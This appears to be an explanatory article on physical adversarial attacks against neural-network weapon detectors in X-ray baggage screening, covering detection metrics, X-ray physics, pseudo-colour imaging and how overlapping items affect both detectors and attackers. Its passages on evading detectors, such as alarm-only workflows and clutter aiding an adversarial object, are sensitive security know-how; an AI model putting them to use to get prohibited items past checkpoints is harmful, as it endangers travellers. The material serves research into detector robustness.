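# Physical adversarial attacks on X-ray security screening

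## Automated X-ray screening and adversarial attacks

X-ray security screening uses a scanner to inspect the contents of bags, parcels and other containers without opening them. Airports, railway stations, customs posts and stadiums all use it. At some checkpoints, software now also examines the image and marks anything that resembles a knife, a gun or another forbidden item. A physical adversarial attack tries to make such software err by changing the scene in front of the sensor, in this case by putting a purpose-made object into the bag, without altering the image file or the computer. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed to be the first study of such an attack on X-ray detection, and the published evidence still centres on their work.

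### From the belt to the screener

A belt carries each bag into the scanner, where a source sends X-rays through it and sensors on the far side record how much of the beam arrives at each point. Most machines measure at two energies, and their software turns the readings into an image whose colours represent classes of material. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) note in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* that the great majority of scanners in service produce a flat image from a single direction, so objects along the same beam path overlap in the image.

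The X-ray image goes to a human screener and, if one is installed, to a prohibited-item detector. The detector is a neural network, a program whose internal numbers (its weights) come from training on labelled examples. It takes in the image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label from a fixed set such as "scissors" or "folding knife", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Detectors tend to produce several boxes for the same object, and a clean-up step discards most of the duplicates. An empty list means that nothing scored highly enough under any of the labels. The bag may still be unsafe, since the detector has no label for items outside its set. The confidence score is also not strictly a probability, because boxes that score 0.8 are not guaranteed to be right 80% of the time.

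At Frankfurt Airport, the software flags items and checkpoint staff make the final decision, according to Airport Industry-News' *Fraport Deploys AI Item Detection Systems at Frankfurt Airport*. A European Union regulation (2023) on items carried by people other than passengers permits such software in combination with explosive detection equipment, and requires the screener to reject or rescreen anything that remains in doubt. The consequences of a software error depend a good deal on this human review. If staff study every image, they may still notice a knife that the detector missed. But Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the European Civil Aviation Conference has approved one system for "alarm-only" workflows. Staff then look only at images that raise an alarm, so they won't see a missed knife unless something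 else in the bag sets one off.

### Where to set the threshold

The system shows the screener only the detector's boxes that score above a confidence threshold. A high threshold produces more misses (prohibited items that the system does not flag), and a low one produces more false alarms (harmless items that it flags). Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) note in *CRaFT-XDet* that misses compromise public security, while false alarms slow the checkpoint and add to the manual work.

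Because prohibited items are rare, loosening the detection threshold to catch more of them can cause many more false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a prohibited item. At a strict threshold, the system might flag 80 of those 100 bags and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. A little under half of the resulting 179 alarms would be real. At a looser threshold, it might flag 95 of the 100 and 5% of the harmless bags, producing 590 alarms, of which about one in six would be real. The operator would find 15 more items but make 396 more fruitless searches. These figures are invented, but the assumed 1% rate of prohibited items is not extreme. In SIXray, a public collection of more than a million scans from subway stations, fewer than 1% of the images contain a prohibited item.

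### Precision, recall and mAP

Researchers mostly report mean average precision (mAP) and rarely report results at one threshold. The attack experiments also use mAP.

A box counts as correct when its label is right and it overlaps the true location well enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5. Given a set of boxes:

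- Precision = correct boxes / all boxes returned
- Recall = correct boxes / all prohibited items present

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Now take a test set that contains five knives, on which a detector returns six boxes with the label "knife". Sorted by confidence, they look like this:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
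| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Each row shows the result with the threshold just below that confidence. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Recall rises by 0.2 at each correct box, so here AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68, or 68 on a scale of 0 to 100. The fifth knife gets no box, so it adds nothing to the sum. The mAP is the mean AP across all classes.

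AP depends on how well a detector ranks its boxes, whereas a checkpoint works at a fixed threshold. The detector here has an AP of 68, but at a threshold of 0.6 it finds three of the five knives and misses 40%. If an attack leaves the six boxes unchanged but adds six false ones, two in each gap between consecutive correct boxes, precision at the correct boxes drops to 1.00, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.33. AP falls 24 points to 44, yet the detector misses no additional knives at any threshold. If an attack instead halves every confidence score, the order of the boxes and the AP stay the same, but no box reaches the 0.6 threshold and the system misses all five knives. A fall in mAP under attack is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong, but it does not imply an equal rise in misses, and a steady mAP does not prove that misses have stayed level.

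Averaging over classes also hides differences between them. On unaltered images, one of the detectors that Liu and colleagues trained had an AP of 96 for scissors and 41 for straight knives. Scores also depend heavily on the overlap requirement. On a set of knife images, Cani and colleagues measured an AP of 86.8 for one detector at an IoU of 0.5, but 41.3 when they averaged over stricter requirements up to 0.95. A loosely drawn box lowers the stricter scores but matters little to a screener who only needs to know which bag to open.

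Hossain and colleagues' detector has an mAP of 93.9 on SIXray. In a separate test, which counts only whether a threat is present and ignores the type of item, it has a recall of 93.9%. The two figures match by coincidence, since they measure different things.

### Detectors and datasets

Four detectors recur in the attack experiments. Faster R-CNN and SSD are general-purpose detectors. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region, while SSD predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. The other two add a module for X-ray images to a general detector. The De-Occlusion Attention Module (DOAM, 2020) uses edge and material information to keep an item's shape distinct when other things overlap it. The Lateral Inhibition Module (LIM, 2021) suppresses irrelevant signals and strengthens object boundaries.

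Three public datasets also recur. OPIXray has 8,885 images of five kinds of cutting tool. HiXray has 45,364 airport images with eight classes of everyday item, including power banks, liquids and laptops, but no guns or knives. SIXray, the subway collection already mentioned, includes guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors. It is not quite clear from the literature how natural the OPIXray images are. Cani and colleagues describe security inspectors staging the scenes at an international airport, while *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls the scans synthetic. Either way, the images are not a sample of ordinary passengers' bags.

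Every image in OPIXray and HiXray shows at least one prohibited item. Precision on these datasets therefore counts false detections only in bags that should be searched anyway, and does not measure how often a detector would stop a traveller with a harmless bag. SIXray has a million images of harmless bags, but its original release lacks the bounding boxes needed to test detectors. Cani and colleagues used a later version with boxes, but it has only 11,401 images and so leaves out nearly all of the harmless ones.

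Detector research has advanced since the attack experiments. Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on six datasets under one protocol and found that no type of design was best everywhere. They were surprised that adding the X-ray-specific modules DOAM and LIM to YOLOv8, a general single-pass detector, made it less accurate on every dataset. YOLOv8 alone averaged an mAP of 79.9 at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 73.4 with DOAM and 73.5 with LIM. They think this is probably because the modules, which their inventors had tested on older architectures, don't fit modern ones well. X-ray-specific design may still help, but DOAM and LIM no longer represent the state of the art.

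Newer work often starts from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Off-the-shelf versions did poorly at first. Velayudhan and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, missed the threats in two sample scans, and they trained a specialised assistant in response. In *DERA*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) adapt Grounding DINO, a detector that takes category names as text, and gain 1.6 to 3.1 AP points on three datasets by giving the detector better information about object edges. They still describe small and thin items as particularly difficult to detect, even without an attack.

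### Adversarial examples

An ordinary detector error is an accident of clutter, angle or thin training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in order to cause an error. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In symbols, if a model f gives the correct answer y for an input x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

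f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. The usual way to find δ turns training around. During training, a computer works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the model's error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The attacker holds the weights fixed, runs the same calculation on the input, and adjusts the input in the direction that increases the error. After some repetitions the model may give a wrong answer about a picture that a person would read without trouble. In this respect an adversarial attack differs from plain concealment, which hides the item from people and software alike.

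A digital attack applies δ directly to the pixels, which requires access to the image file that a traveller does not have. A physical attack must work through real objects and a real sensor, so limits on what the attacker can make and what the sensor can record replace the limit ε. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that cause a classifier to misread road signs. Both rely on patterns that a camera records, but an X-ray scanner does not record most of these.

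Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the direction of change exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. The black-box setting is the realistic one for a checkpoint, and in a severe form, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, no inspector will let someone test the system repeatedly. The attacker therefore has to use a surrogate model, which NIST calls a substitute model. This is a detector that the attacker holds and can attack with full knowledge, as a stand-in for the unknown target. The attack must then transfer, meaning that it must work on a model it was not designed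 for. Transfer happens often enough in other fields to be a standard technique. One explanation NIST mentions is that models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. White-box results are still useful as a test of the worst case.

An attacker may want either of the two errors, but the more serious one is a miss, where a prohibited item passes without a box. Liu and colleagues treat a miss as a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label, here "background". Most of their work concerns the easier untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as a success. This criterion is generous for screening because all five OPIXray classes are cutting tools. A folding knife that the detector labels a utility knife counts as a successful attack and lowers the mAP, although the screener would still see a box around a blade.

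The other error is a false alarm, where the detector draws a box on the image of a harmless bag. Searching one such bag takes a few minutes. Many false alarms at once could slow a checkpoint, and an attack that caused this would be close to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, a deliberate disruption of other people's timely access to a service. The operator might also respond by raising the confidence threshold, which would let more prohibited items through.

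## What an X-ray image records and what it loses

Most physical attacks on image-recognition software use a printed pattern, which the attacker computes and puts where a camera will photograph it. The attack works only if enough of the pattern appears in the photograph. A printed pattern doesn't appear in an X-ray image, because the scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through an object, and a layer of ink blocks almost none of the beam.

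### Attacks that rely on a camera

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced a sticker that misleads a classifier, a model that gives the whole picture one label. They pasted a draft of the sticker into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted it to raise the average probability of a label they had chosen, so the finished patch did not depend on any one scene. They then printed it on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. The classifier's label changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99% confidence. In digital tests a picture of a real toaster had much less effect, so the patch did more than resemble a toaster. The printed patch was less effective against a phone app whose model had not been used in the design, and had some effect there only when it filled a large part of the image.

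Road signs became the other standard example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained, and whose weights they knew, then misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They also explained that the change to an object must be large enough for the camera to detect, use colours a printer can reproduce, and still work when distance, angle and lighting vary.

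Printed patterns still work on later models. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector recognised a pedestrian holding a blank sheet of paper with a confidence above 0.9, but failed completely when the sheet carried the adversarial pattern. The sheet hid just as much of the body in both cases, so the pattern must have caused the failure. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) needed only the confidence scores that a detector returns. Its patches suppressed the original top detection in 77.5% of images for YOLOv5 and in 59.1% for YOLOS, which has a different type of network. These are digital results, though a small pilot with printed patches suggests that some of the effect carries over to photographs.

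Physical attacks have been less effective outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested photographs of 30 types of printed patch. The detector's average precision for people recovered from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres, and stronger light also weakened the attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published road-sign attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the vehicles keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment until the car has passed. Results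 against a research model can therefore overstate the effect on a finished product, and the same caution applies to baggage scanners.

All these attacks alter how a surface looks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) divides physical attacks into texture-based ones, which recolour an object's whole surface, and patch-based ones, which add a local pattern. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two categories to benchmark 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors. Liu and colleagues cite attacks on other sensors. Some researchers misled infrared pedestrian detectors with small bulbs and special clothing, and others attacked a combination of cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier attack on a full-body X-ray scanner, but its target was not a neural network.

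### How matter weakens an X-ray beam

Take a narrow beam of X-rays that all have the same energy, and let it enter a very thin layer of some material. The layer removes a small fraction of the beam, in proportion to its thickness Δx:

ΔI / I = −μ Δx

Here I is the intensity that reaches the layer and ΔI is the change in it, which is negative because the beam gets weaker. The constant μ depends on the material. A thicker object is a stack of thin layers, each of which removes the same fraction of whatever reaches it. Divide an object of thickness x into n equal layers. Each layer passes a fraction 1 − μx/n of the beam, so the whole stack passes (1 − μx/n)ⁿ. As the layers become thinner and more numerous, this product approaches exp(−μx), where exp(a) stands for e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power a. The result is the attenuation law:

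I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

- I₀ is the intensity with nothing in the way.
- I is the intensity behind the object.
- x is the distance that the beam travels through the material, in centimetres.
- μ is the linear attenuation coefficient, per centimetre. The larger it is, the faster the material weakens the beam.

A material with μ = 0.2 per cm transmits 82% of the beam at a thickness of 1 cm, 37% at 5 cm and 14% at 10 cm. Each additional 3.5 cm or so halves the transmitted beam.

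The coefficient depends on the material's density, the elements in it and the energy of the X-rays. Its values are publicly available. *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients*, by Hubbell and Seltzer, tabulates the coefficient divided by density for the elements from hydrogen to uranium and for 48 other substances. If the beam crosses more than one material, the products μx for each stretch add up, which is why overlapping items merge in the image.

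### Why print disappears

Suppose the ink on a printed patch is 0.001 cm thick and has μ = 0.2 per cm. Then μx = 0.0002, and the ink passes exp(−0.0002) = 0.9998, or 99.98%, of the beam. The paper underneath weakens the beam equally everywhere, so an inked spot and a bare one differ by only 0.02%. Liu and colleagues define the detector's input on the usual 256-level scale for digital images. The difference is about 0.05 of a level, and rounding to whole levels erases it.

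In a camera image of the same sheet, the contrast is nearly 4,000 times as great as in the X-ray image. White paper might reflect 80% of the light and black ink 5%, a difference of about 190 levels. These numbers are illustrative, but even an ink with ten times the attenuation coefficient would change the X-ray image by only half a level, because there is so little ink in the beam's path.

Another reason colour disappears is that X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible light. Liu and colleagues give a range of 0.001 to 10 nanometres for X-rays and 390 to 780 for visible light. A dye looks red because its molecules absorb some visible wavelengths and not others, which depends on the electrons that bind the atoms together. At the energies that baggage scanners use, an X-ray photon carries far more energy than a chemical bond, so the bonds hardly matter. The image depends instead on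 which elements lie in the beam and how much of each, so a red shirt and a blue shirt of the same cotton look alike in it.

An X-ray scanner also doesn't single out an object's front surface. Each reading combines everything between the source and the sensor, whereas a camera records only light from the nearest surface, with its highlights and shadows. Turning a printed sheet to face away from a camera would ruin a patch attack, but turning it over in an X-ray scanner would only mirror its image, which is nearly blank either way.

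### Telling material from thickness

A single X-ray reading cannot identify a material. Taking the natural logarithm (ln), which undoes exp, of both sides of the attenuation law gives

ln(I/I₀) = −μx.

The reading determines the product μx, but not μ or x separately. A thick piece of a weakly attenuating material can therefore produce the same reading as a thin piece of a strongly attenuating one, and a scanner that measures at one energy then shows both in the same shade of grey.

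Dual-energy imaging adds a second reading at a different X-ray energy. The thickness is the same for both readings, but the attenuation coefficient is not. Dividing one logarithm by the other gives

R = ln(I_low/I₀_low) / ln(I_high/I₀_high) = (−μ_low · x) / (−μ_high · x) = μ_low / μ_high.

The thickness x cancels, leaving a property of the material. For example, an invented material A could have μ = 0.20 per cm at the low energy and 0.16 per cm at the high energy, while an invented material B could have 4 and 2 per cm.

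| Material | Thickness | Passes at low energy | Passes at high energy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cm | 37% | 45% | 1.25 |
| A | 10 cm | 14% | 20% | 1.25 |
| B | 0.25 cm | 37% | 61% | 2.00 |
| B | 0.5 cm | 14% | 37% | 2.00 |

At the low energy, 5 cm of A and 0.25 cm of B look the same. The second reading distinguishes them, and doubling the thickness of either material does not change R.

R differs between materials because X-rays lose intensity in two main ways. In photoelectric absorption, an atom absorbs the photon completely. According to Hossain and colleagues, this contribution to μ grows approximately with the fourth power of the atomic number Z (the number of protons in the atom) and falls approximately with the cube of the photon energy. Doubling the energy therefore cuts it to about an eighth. Ignoring density, it is about 350 times larger for iron (Z = 26) than for carbon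 (Z = 6). In Compton scattering, a photon bounces off an electron and leaves the beam. This contribution depends mainly on density and changes much less with energy.

In light materials such as plastic or cloth, Compton scattering tends to account for most of the loss at both energies, so their two coefficients are close together and R is not far above 1. In heavier elements, photoelectric absorption is large at the low energy and much smaller at the high one, which makes R larger. Hossain and colleagues write that photoelectric absorption dominates the low-energy image and Compton scattering the high-energy one, which is a fair description for metals but generally not for light materials.

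Real scanners only approximate this calculation, because their sources emit a broad range of energies. According to *Detection of organic materials by spectrometric radiography method* (Naydenov, 2008), most luggage systems use two kinds of sensor. A thin one responds to the low-energy part of the beam and lets the rest through, and a thick one absorbs nearly all of the rest. Each reading covers a band of energies, so x no longer cancels exactly.

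Suppose the low-energy sensor receives equal amounts of two energies, at which a material has μ = 0.6 and μ = 0.2 per cm, while the high-energy sensor receives a single energy at which μ = 0.15 per cm. R is then 2.5 for 1 cm of the material but only 1.8 for 10 cm, because the first few centimetres absorb most of the less penetrating X-rays and leave a more penetrating beam. Without correction, this effect, called beam hardening, would make one material look like two. Calibration with known samples reduces the error, and Naydenov's method relies on reference samples of different materials and thicknesses.

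The ratio is also unreliable at both extremes of thickness. Very dense objects block so much of the beam that noise swamps the signal. With something as thin as ink, both logarithms are close to zero, so R is one tiny, noisy number divided by another, and measuring at a second energy does not recover the printed pattern.

### From the ratio to pseudo-colour

The scanner's software next turns the readings into a picture that a person can search quickly. It estimates an effective atomic number from how attenuation varies with energy. This is the atomic number a pure element would need to behave like the material in the beam. A look-up table assigns a colour to each value. On the Rapiscan scanner in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019), organic materials, which have a low atomic number, appear orange, metals appear blue, and anything between the two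 appears green. A green area can therefore be a single material of intermediate atomic number or a mixture of organic matter and metal along the same path. The estimated material sets the hue, and the total attenuation mostly determines how dark the colour is, so a thick stack of paper is a deeper orange than a thin one.

These colours are unrelated to an object's visible colour, so a steel tool is blue whether its paint is red or yellow. They identify only broad classes of material. A metal spoon and a metal knife can therefore have the same colour, and a detector has to separate them mainly by shape.

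The look-up tables are not public. The 2019 work on airport screening describes Rapiscan's scheme as proprietary, and Liu and colleagues found that the whole imaging process is confidential and varies considerably between types of machine, so the same object can appear in somewhat different shades on two scanners. These differences make an attack harder to design, but they also make it harder for developers to move a detection model to a new machine.

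Research detectors nevertheless learn mostly from these coloured images. Of the 15 public datasets that Cani and colleagues list, 14 come from dual-energy scanners and include colour images. The 2019 work used the coloured version, which human screeners normally see, even though the separate low- and high-energy scans were available. Colouring may lose some information, since a table designed for human eyes need not keep every difference between the two readings.

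Hossain and colleagues try to recover part of the lost energy information. They treat the red and green channels of the coloured image as a stand-in for the low-energy reading and the blue channel as a stand-in for the high-energy one. They call this a heuristic, and it is a rough one, because the manufacturer simply chose blue to display metal and the blue channel does not contain the high-energy measurement itself. They acknowledge that a scanner with another colour scheme may need a new calibration.

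### What an object can still change

For an object made of one material, the reading at each point of the image depends on μ · t, where t is the length of the beam's path through the object at that point. Paint, print and gloss do not affect the reading. The object's outline encloses the region where t is greater than zero, and the values of t inside it form a thickness profile, which appears as lighter and darker areas. The material determines μ at both energies, and therefore the pseudo-colour. Position determines where the object appears in the image and what it overlaps. It also includes orientation, which can change both the outline and the thickness profile.

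Suppose a coin is 2 cm across and 0.2 cm thick, with μ = 4 per cm. If it lies flat across the beam, it appears as a disc and lets through 45% of the X-rays. On its edge, it appears as a narrow strip, and the X-rays through the middle cross 2 cm of metal, which lets through only 0.03%. The two images differ in both outline and brightness. A patch on a road sign also looks different from another angle, but the camera mostly records the same pattern in distorted form.

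In other respects, a scanner is more predictable than a camera. Its X-ray source barely varies, unlike daylight, and the belt carries every bag through the same tunnel. There is therefore little of the variation in light and distance that weakened printed patches in Zheng and colleagues' tests. An attacker has fewer properties to alter than with a camera, but also less variation in the imaging to allow for, apart from objects shifting and turning inside the bag.

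It is less clear how much the loss of surface texture hampers an attack. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks respond more strongly to texture than to shape, which would leave an attacker with only the weaker cue, shape. But much of the research on this question concerns ordinary photographs. A network trained on X-ray images never had surface colour to learn from and may rely more on outlines. Michael and colleagues' gains from better edge information suggest this but are not conclusive.

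X-ray images have some texture, though less than photographs. Liu and colleagues also call them "texture-free", and Cani and colleagues list a lack of texture among the difficulties of automated screening, but both descriptions are too strong if taken literally. A circuit board produces a dense pattern in an X-ray image, as do a zip, a coil of cable and the ridged sole of a shoe. If the sole alternates between 1 and 1.5 cm of a material with μ = 0.2 per cm, it passes 82% of the beam in the grooves and 74% at the ridges. That is a difference of about 20 grey levels, 400 times the difference made by the ink. A detector can respond to such patterns, which come from variations in thickness and internal structure, just as it responds to an outline. An attacker has to build the pattern into a solid object and can't simply print it, as they could to attack a camera.

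## How overlapping items affect detector and attacker

Each point of an X-ray image combines everything in the beam's path, so overlapping items seldom hide a knife completely. They make it fainter, change its colour and superimpose the edges of other objects on it. This causes detectors to miss knives even without an attack. Overlap also interferes with an adversarial object, since other items in a crowded bag can overlap it too.

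### Why a front item does not hide a rear one

Suppose that a beam crosses a book and then a blade. The transmission T of an item is the fraction of the beam that it lets through. By the attenuation law, the book has a transmission of T₁ = exp(−μ₁x₁), and the blade passes a fraction T₂ = exp(−μ₂x₂) of whatever reaches it. The fraction that arrives at the sensor is

T = T₁ · T₂ = exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂)).

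When items overlap, the attenuation μx of each item adds along the beam, so their transmissions multiply. Where the material varies from point to point, Hossain and colleagues replace the sum with an integral of μ along the beam's path, using a separate integral for each X-ray energy.

Overlapping items in an X-ray image look more like sheets of tinted glass held up to a window than like objects in a photograph, where a book hides a blade only if the book is in front. If the book passes 50% of the X-ray beam and the blade 40%, the sensor receives 20%, whichever is in front.

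### Fainter, and in a different colour

If the contents of a bag pass 0.8 of the beam at one spot and a prohibited item lowers this to 0.6, the difference is 0.2, or about 51 levels on the 256-level scale. If a stack of other items that passes 0.1 of the beam then covers the whole area, the two values become 0.08 and 0.06, and the difference shrinks to 0.02, or about 5 levels.

The ratio between the two values is still 0.75, so with a perfect sensor the software could brighten the image and lose nothing. Real sensors are noisy, partly because X-rays arrive as separate photons. A reading that averages N photons typically fluctuates by about √N. If an unobstructed beam delivers 10,000 photons per reading (an invented figure), the same item produces these counts:

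| Stack passes | Photons beside the item | Photons through the item | Difference | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no stack) | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 800 | 600 | 200 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The item still stands out clearly from the noise at 10% but not at 0.1%, and brightening the image would also brighten the noise.

Most clutter is also uneven. If a strap and a blade each transmit 75% of the beam, the area where they cross transmits 56%. The blade's outline remains visible through the strap, but the strap's edges also appear across the blade. A detector has to determine which edges belong together, and may have to do so even where the contrast is good.

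Overlap changes the pseudo-colour too, because the scanner estimates a single material for everything in the beam's path. The invented attenuations below show how R, the ratio of low-energy to high-energy attenuation, changes when an organic layer lies over a metal one.

| In the beam | Attenuation, low energy | Attenuation, high energy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Organic | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
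| Metal + organic | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Metal + two organic layers | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.36 |

A metal object's colour in the X-ray image moves towards that of organic material as more items overlap it. If clothes cover half of a blade, its two halves can have different colours.

Some of this mixing is reversible. If the organic layer extends beyond the metal, the neighbouring area shows the layer's attenuations alone, 1.2 and 1.0. Subtracting these from the combined values recovers the metal's 1.0 and 0.5. This works only if the layer is the same in both places, which is unlikely in a suitcase. A detector receives the combined image and has to learn any such correction from examples.

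### How much overlap costs a detector

Researchers call this overlap occlusion, a word that in photography means hiding. The standard test comes from *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the OPIXray dataset and the DOAM module. Later descriptions are unclear about how the images were made, but according to the paper, the backgrounds are real scans of bags, and the knives and scissors were inserted with professional software. The airport uses images of this kind to train its inspectors.

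Inserting an item this way is physically reasonable because the transmissions of overlapping items multiply. Checkpoints use the technique to keep screeners alert. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) describes it as relatively simple for flat images. It is much harder in computed tomography (CT) because the scan produces a three-dimensional volume, and an inserted gun must not pass through a shoe that is already there.

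Wei and colleagues divided their 1,776 test images into three groups: 922 with little or no occlusion, 548 with partial occlusion and 306 with severe or full occlusion. They tested the SSD detector on each group, with and without DOAM, and measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Occlusion | SSD | SSD with DOAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 75.5 | 77.9 | 2.4 |
| Partial | 69.5 | 72.5 | 2.9 |
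| Severe or full | 66.3 | 70.8 | 4.5 |

SSD loses about nine points between the first group and the last. DOAM reduces the loss to about seven, and its advantage grows with occlusion, as its designers intended. The module first filters the image for edges and learns to strengthen those that belong to prohibited items. It then averages over small regions to capture colour and texture, which depend on the material. It uses both to compute a map of weights that gives some parts of the image more influence on the result.

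Edge information seems to account for much of DOAM's benefit. Over the whole test set, SSD scored 70.9 alone, 72.3 when Wei and colleagues added an edge image to its input, 72.8 with DOAM's edge branch and 74.0 with the full module. This fits the strap example, in which the blade's outline remained visible despite the overlap.

The nine-point drop is a rough measure of the effect of overlap. The groups contain different images, not the same items under increasing overlap, so they may differ in other ways. Wei and colleagues define the levels in words, not by measured attenuation. The last group is also small, with only 41 utility knives, so a few images can noticeably shift a class's score.

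Overlap also does not explain why some classes are much harder to detect than others. Scissors are the easiest class to detect, with an AP of 93 for SSD compared with 35 for straight knives, yet they are the second most occluded. Wei and colleagues' counts put 22% of scissors in the severe group, compared with 27% of straight knives and only 12% of folding and utility knives, although they describe scissors as the least occluded class and straight knives as the most. Scissors are more likely easy to detect because of their distinctive shape.

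Overlap lowers the scores of newer detectors less. Cani and colleagues repeated the test with ten detectors, and all scored lower on the severe group than on the first, but by only 1.2 to 4.9 points. YOLOv8 fell from 87.7 to 85.2. For three of the ten, the score on the middle group did not fall between the other two. Even on the severe group, adding DOAM to YOLOv8 lowered its score by about eight points, to 77.3.

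Overlap may still matter considerably. Cani and colleagues also tested the detectors on PIDray, a dataset of scans from airports, subways and railway stations that includes deliberately hidden items. YOLOv8 scored 91.1 on images with one prohibited item, 91.4 on images with several and 79.7 on images with hidden items. Across the ten detectors, scores were about 11 to 20 points lower on hidden items than on single-item images. None of these images contained an object designed to mislead the software, so the drop is a baseline for judging attacks. An adversarial object is useful to an attacker only if it achieves more than skilful packing does.

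*Prohibited Items Segmentation via Occlusion-aware Bilayer Modeling* (2025) identifies severe overlap as one of two critical differences between X-ray images and ordinary photographs. One part of its network estimates where something overlaps the prohibited item, and a second part uses that estimate to trace the item's outline. To train the network, the researchers labeled the overlapping areas in two existing datasets, one of them PIDray.

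Overlap also makes it harder to generate realistic training data. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) reports that items produced by an image generator look too clear compared with those in real bags, and a detector trained on them may learn to rely on an unobstructed view. The proposed remedy blends another object from the same bag over the generated item, with adjustable strength. It does this in the generator's internal representation rather than by multiplying transmissions, so it imitates the look of overlap more than its physics.

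### The same clutter from the attacker's side

Overlapping items weaken an adversarial object's effect on the image just as they weaken a knife's. If they let through only 10% of the beam, the object changes the image by a tenth as much as it would in an empty bag. An uneven stack also weakens some parts of the object more than others and adds edges that were not in the design. The object's pseudo-colour shifts in the same way as the metal layer's. Liu and colleagues therefore count overlap as one of the two main obstacles to an attack on X-ray detection, along with the loss of colour and texture.

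Clutter can also help the attacker, because it weakens the evidence of the prohibited item. Suppose a detector flags a knife when its confidence is at least 0.60. In a tidy bag, its confidence is 0.90, and an adversarial object lowers this by 0.35 to 0.55, so the detector misses the knife. In a cluttered bag, the confidence might start at 0.65, but the object, at a tenth of its strength, lowers it by only 0.035 to 0.615, and the attack fails. If the clutter had instead lowered the confidence to 0.62, the same weakened object would have reduced it to 0.585, and the detector would have missed the knife. Detectors do not respond in such simple proportion, but the example shows why clutter could help or hinder the attack. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

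Movement is a further difficulty for the attacker. The attacker packs the bag, but its contents can settle or slide on the way to the scanner, and the bag may arrive at any angle. If the bag turns on the belt but stays on the same side, the image rotates and the items keep their outlines and overlaps. If it comes to rest on another side, the outlines and overlaps can change. Two small items 10 cm apart along the beam appear at the same spot in the image. Tilting the bag by an angle θ separates them by 10 · sin θ cm, which is 2.6 cm at 15 degrees and 5 cm at 30. Tilting can also make items overlap that were side by side in the image.

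This dependence on viewpoint is also a weakness of the scanner. Hong, Zhou and Xu (2025) add a second view in *DAGNet* because single-view machines often fail to capture complete information about stacked items. But the operator can rescan a doubtful bag at another angle, whereas the attacker gets no second attempt. A reliable attack therefore has to work across many possible arrangements, much as Brown and colleagues designed their printed patch to work at many positions and rotations.

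### Covering an item is concealment

Liu and colleagues' attack does not cover the prohibited item with something X-rays cannot penetrate, although that may seem simpler. They give two reasons for excluding this. The first is that a bag may lie in any position, so the cover and the item will often not line up with the beam. They argue this without measuring it, and it is the weaker reason because a cover that encloses the item would work from every side.

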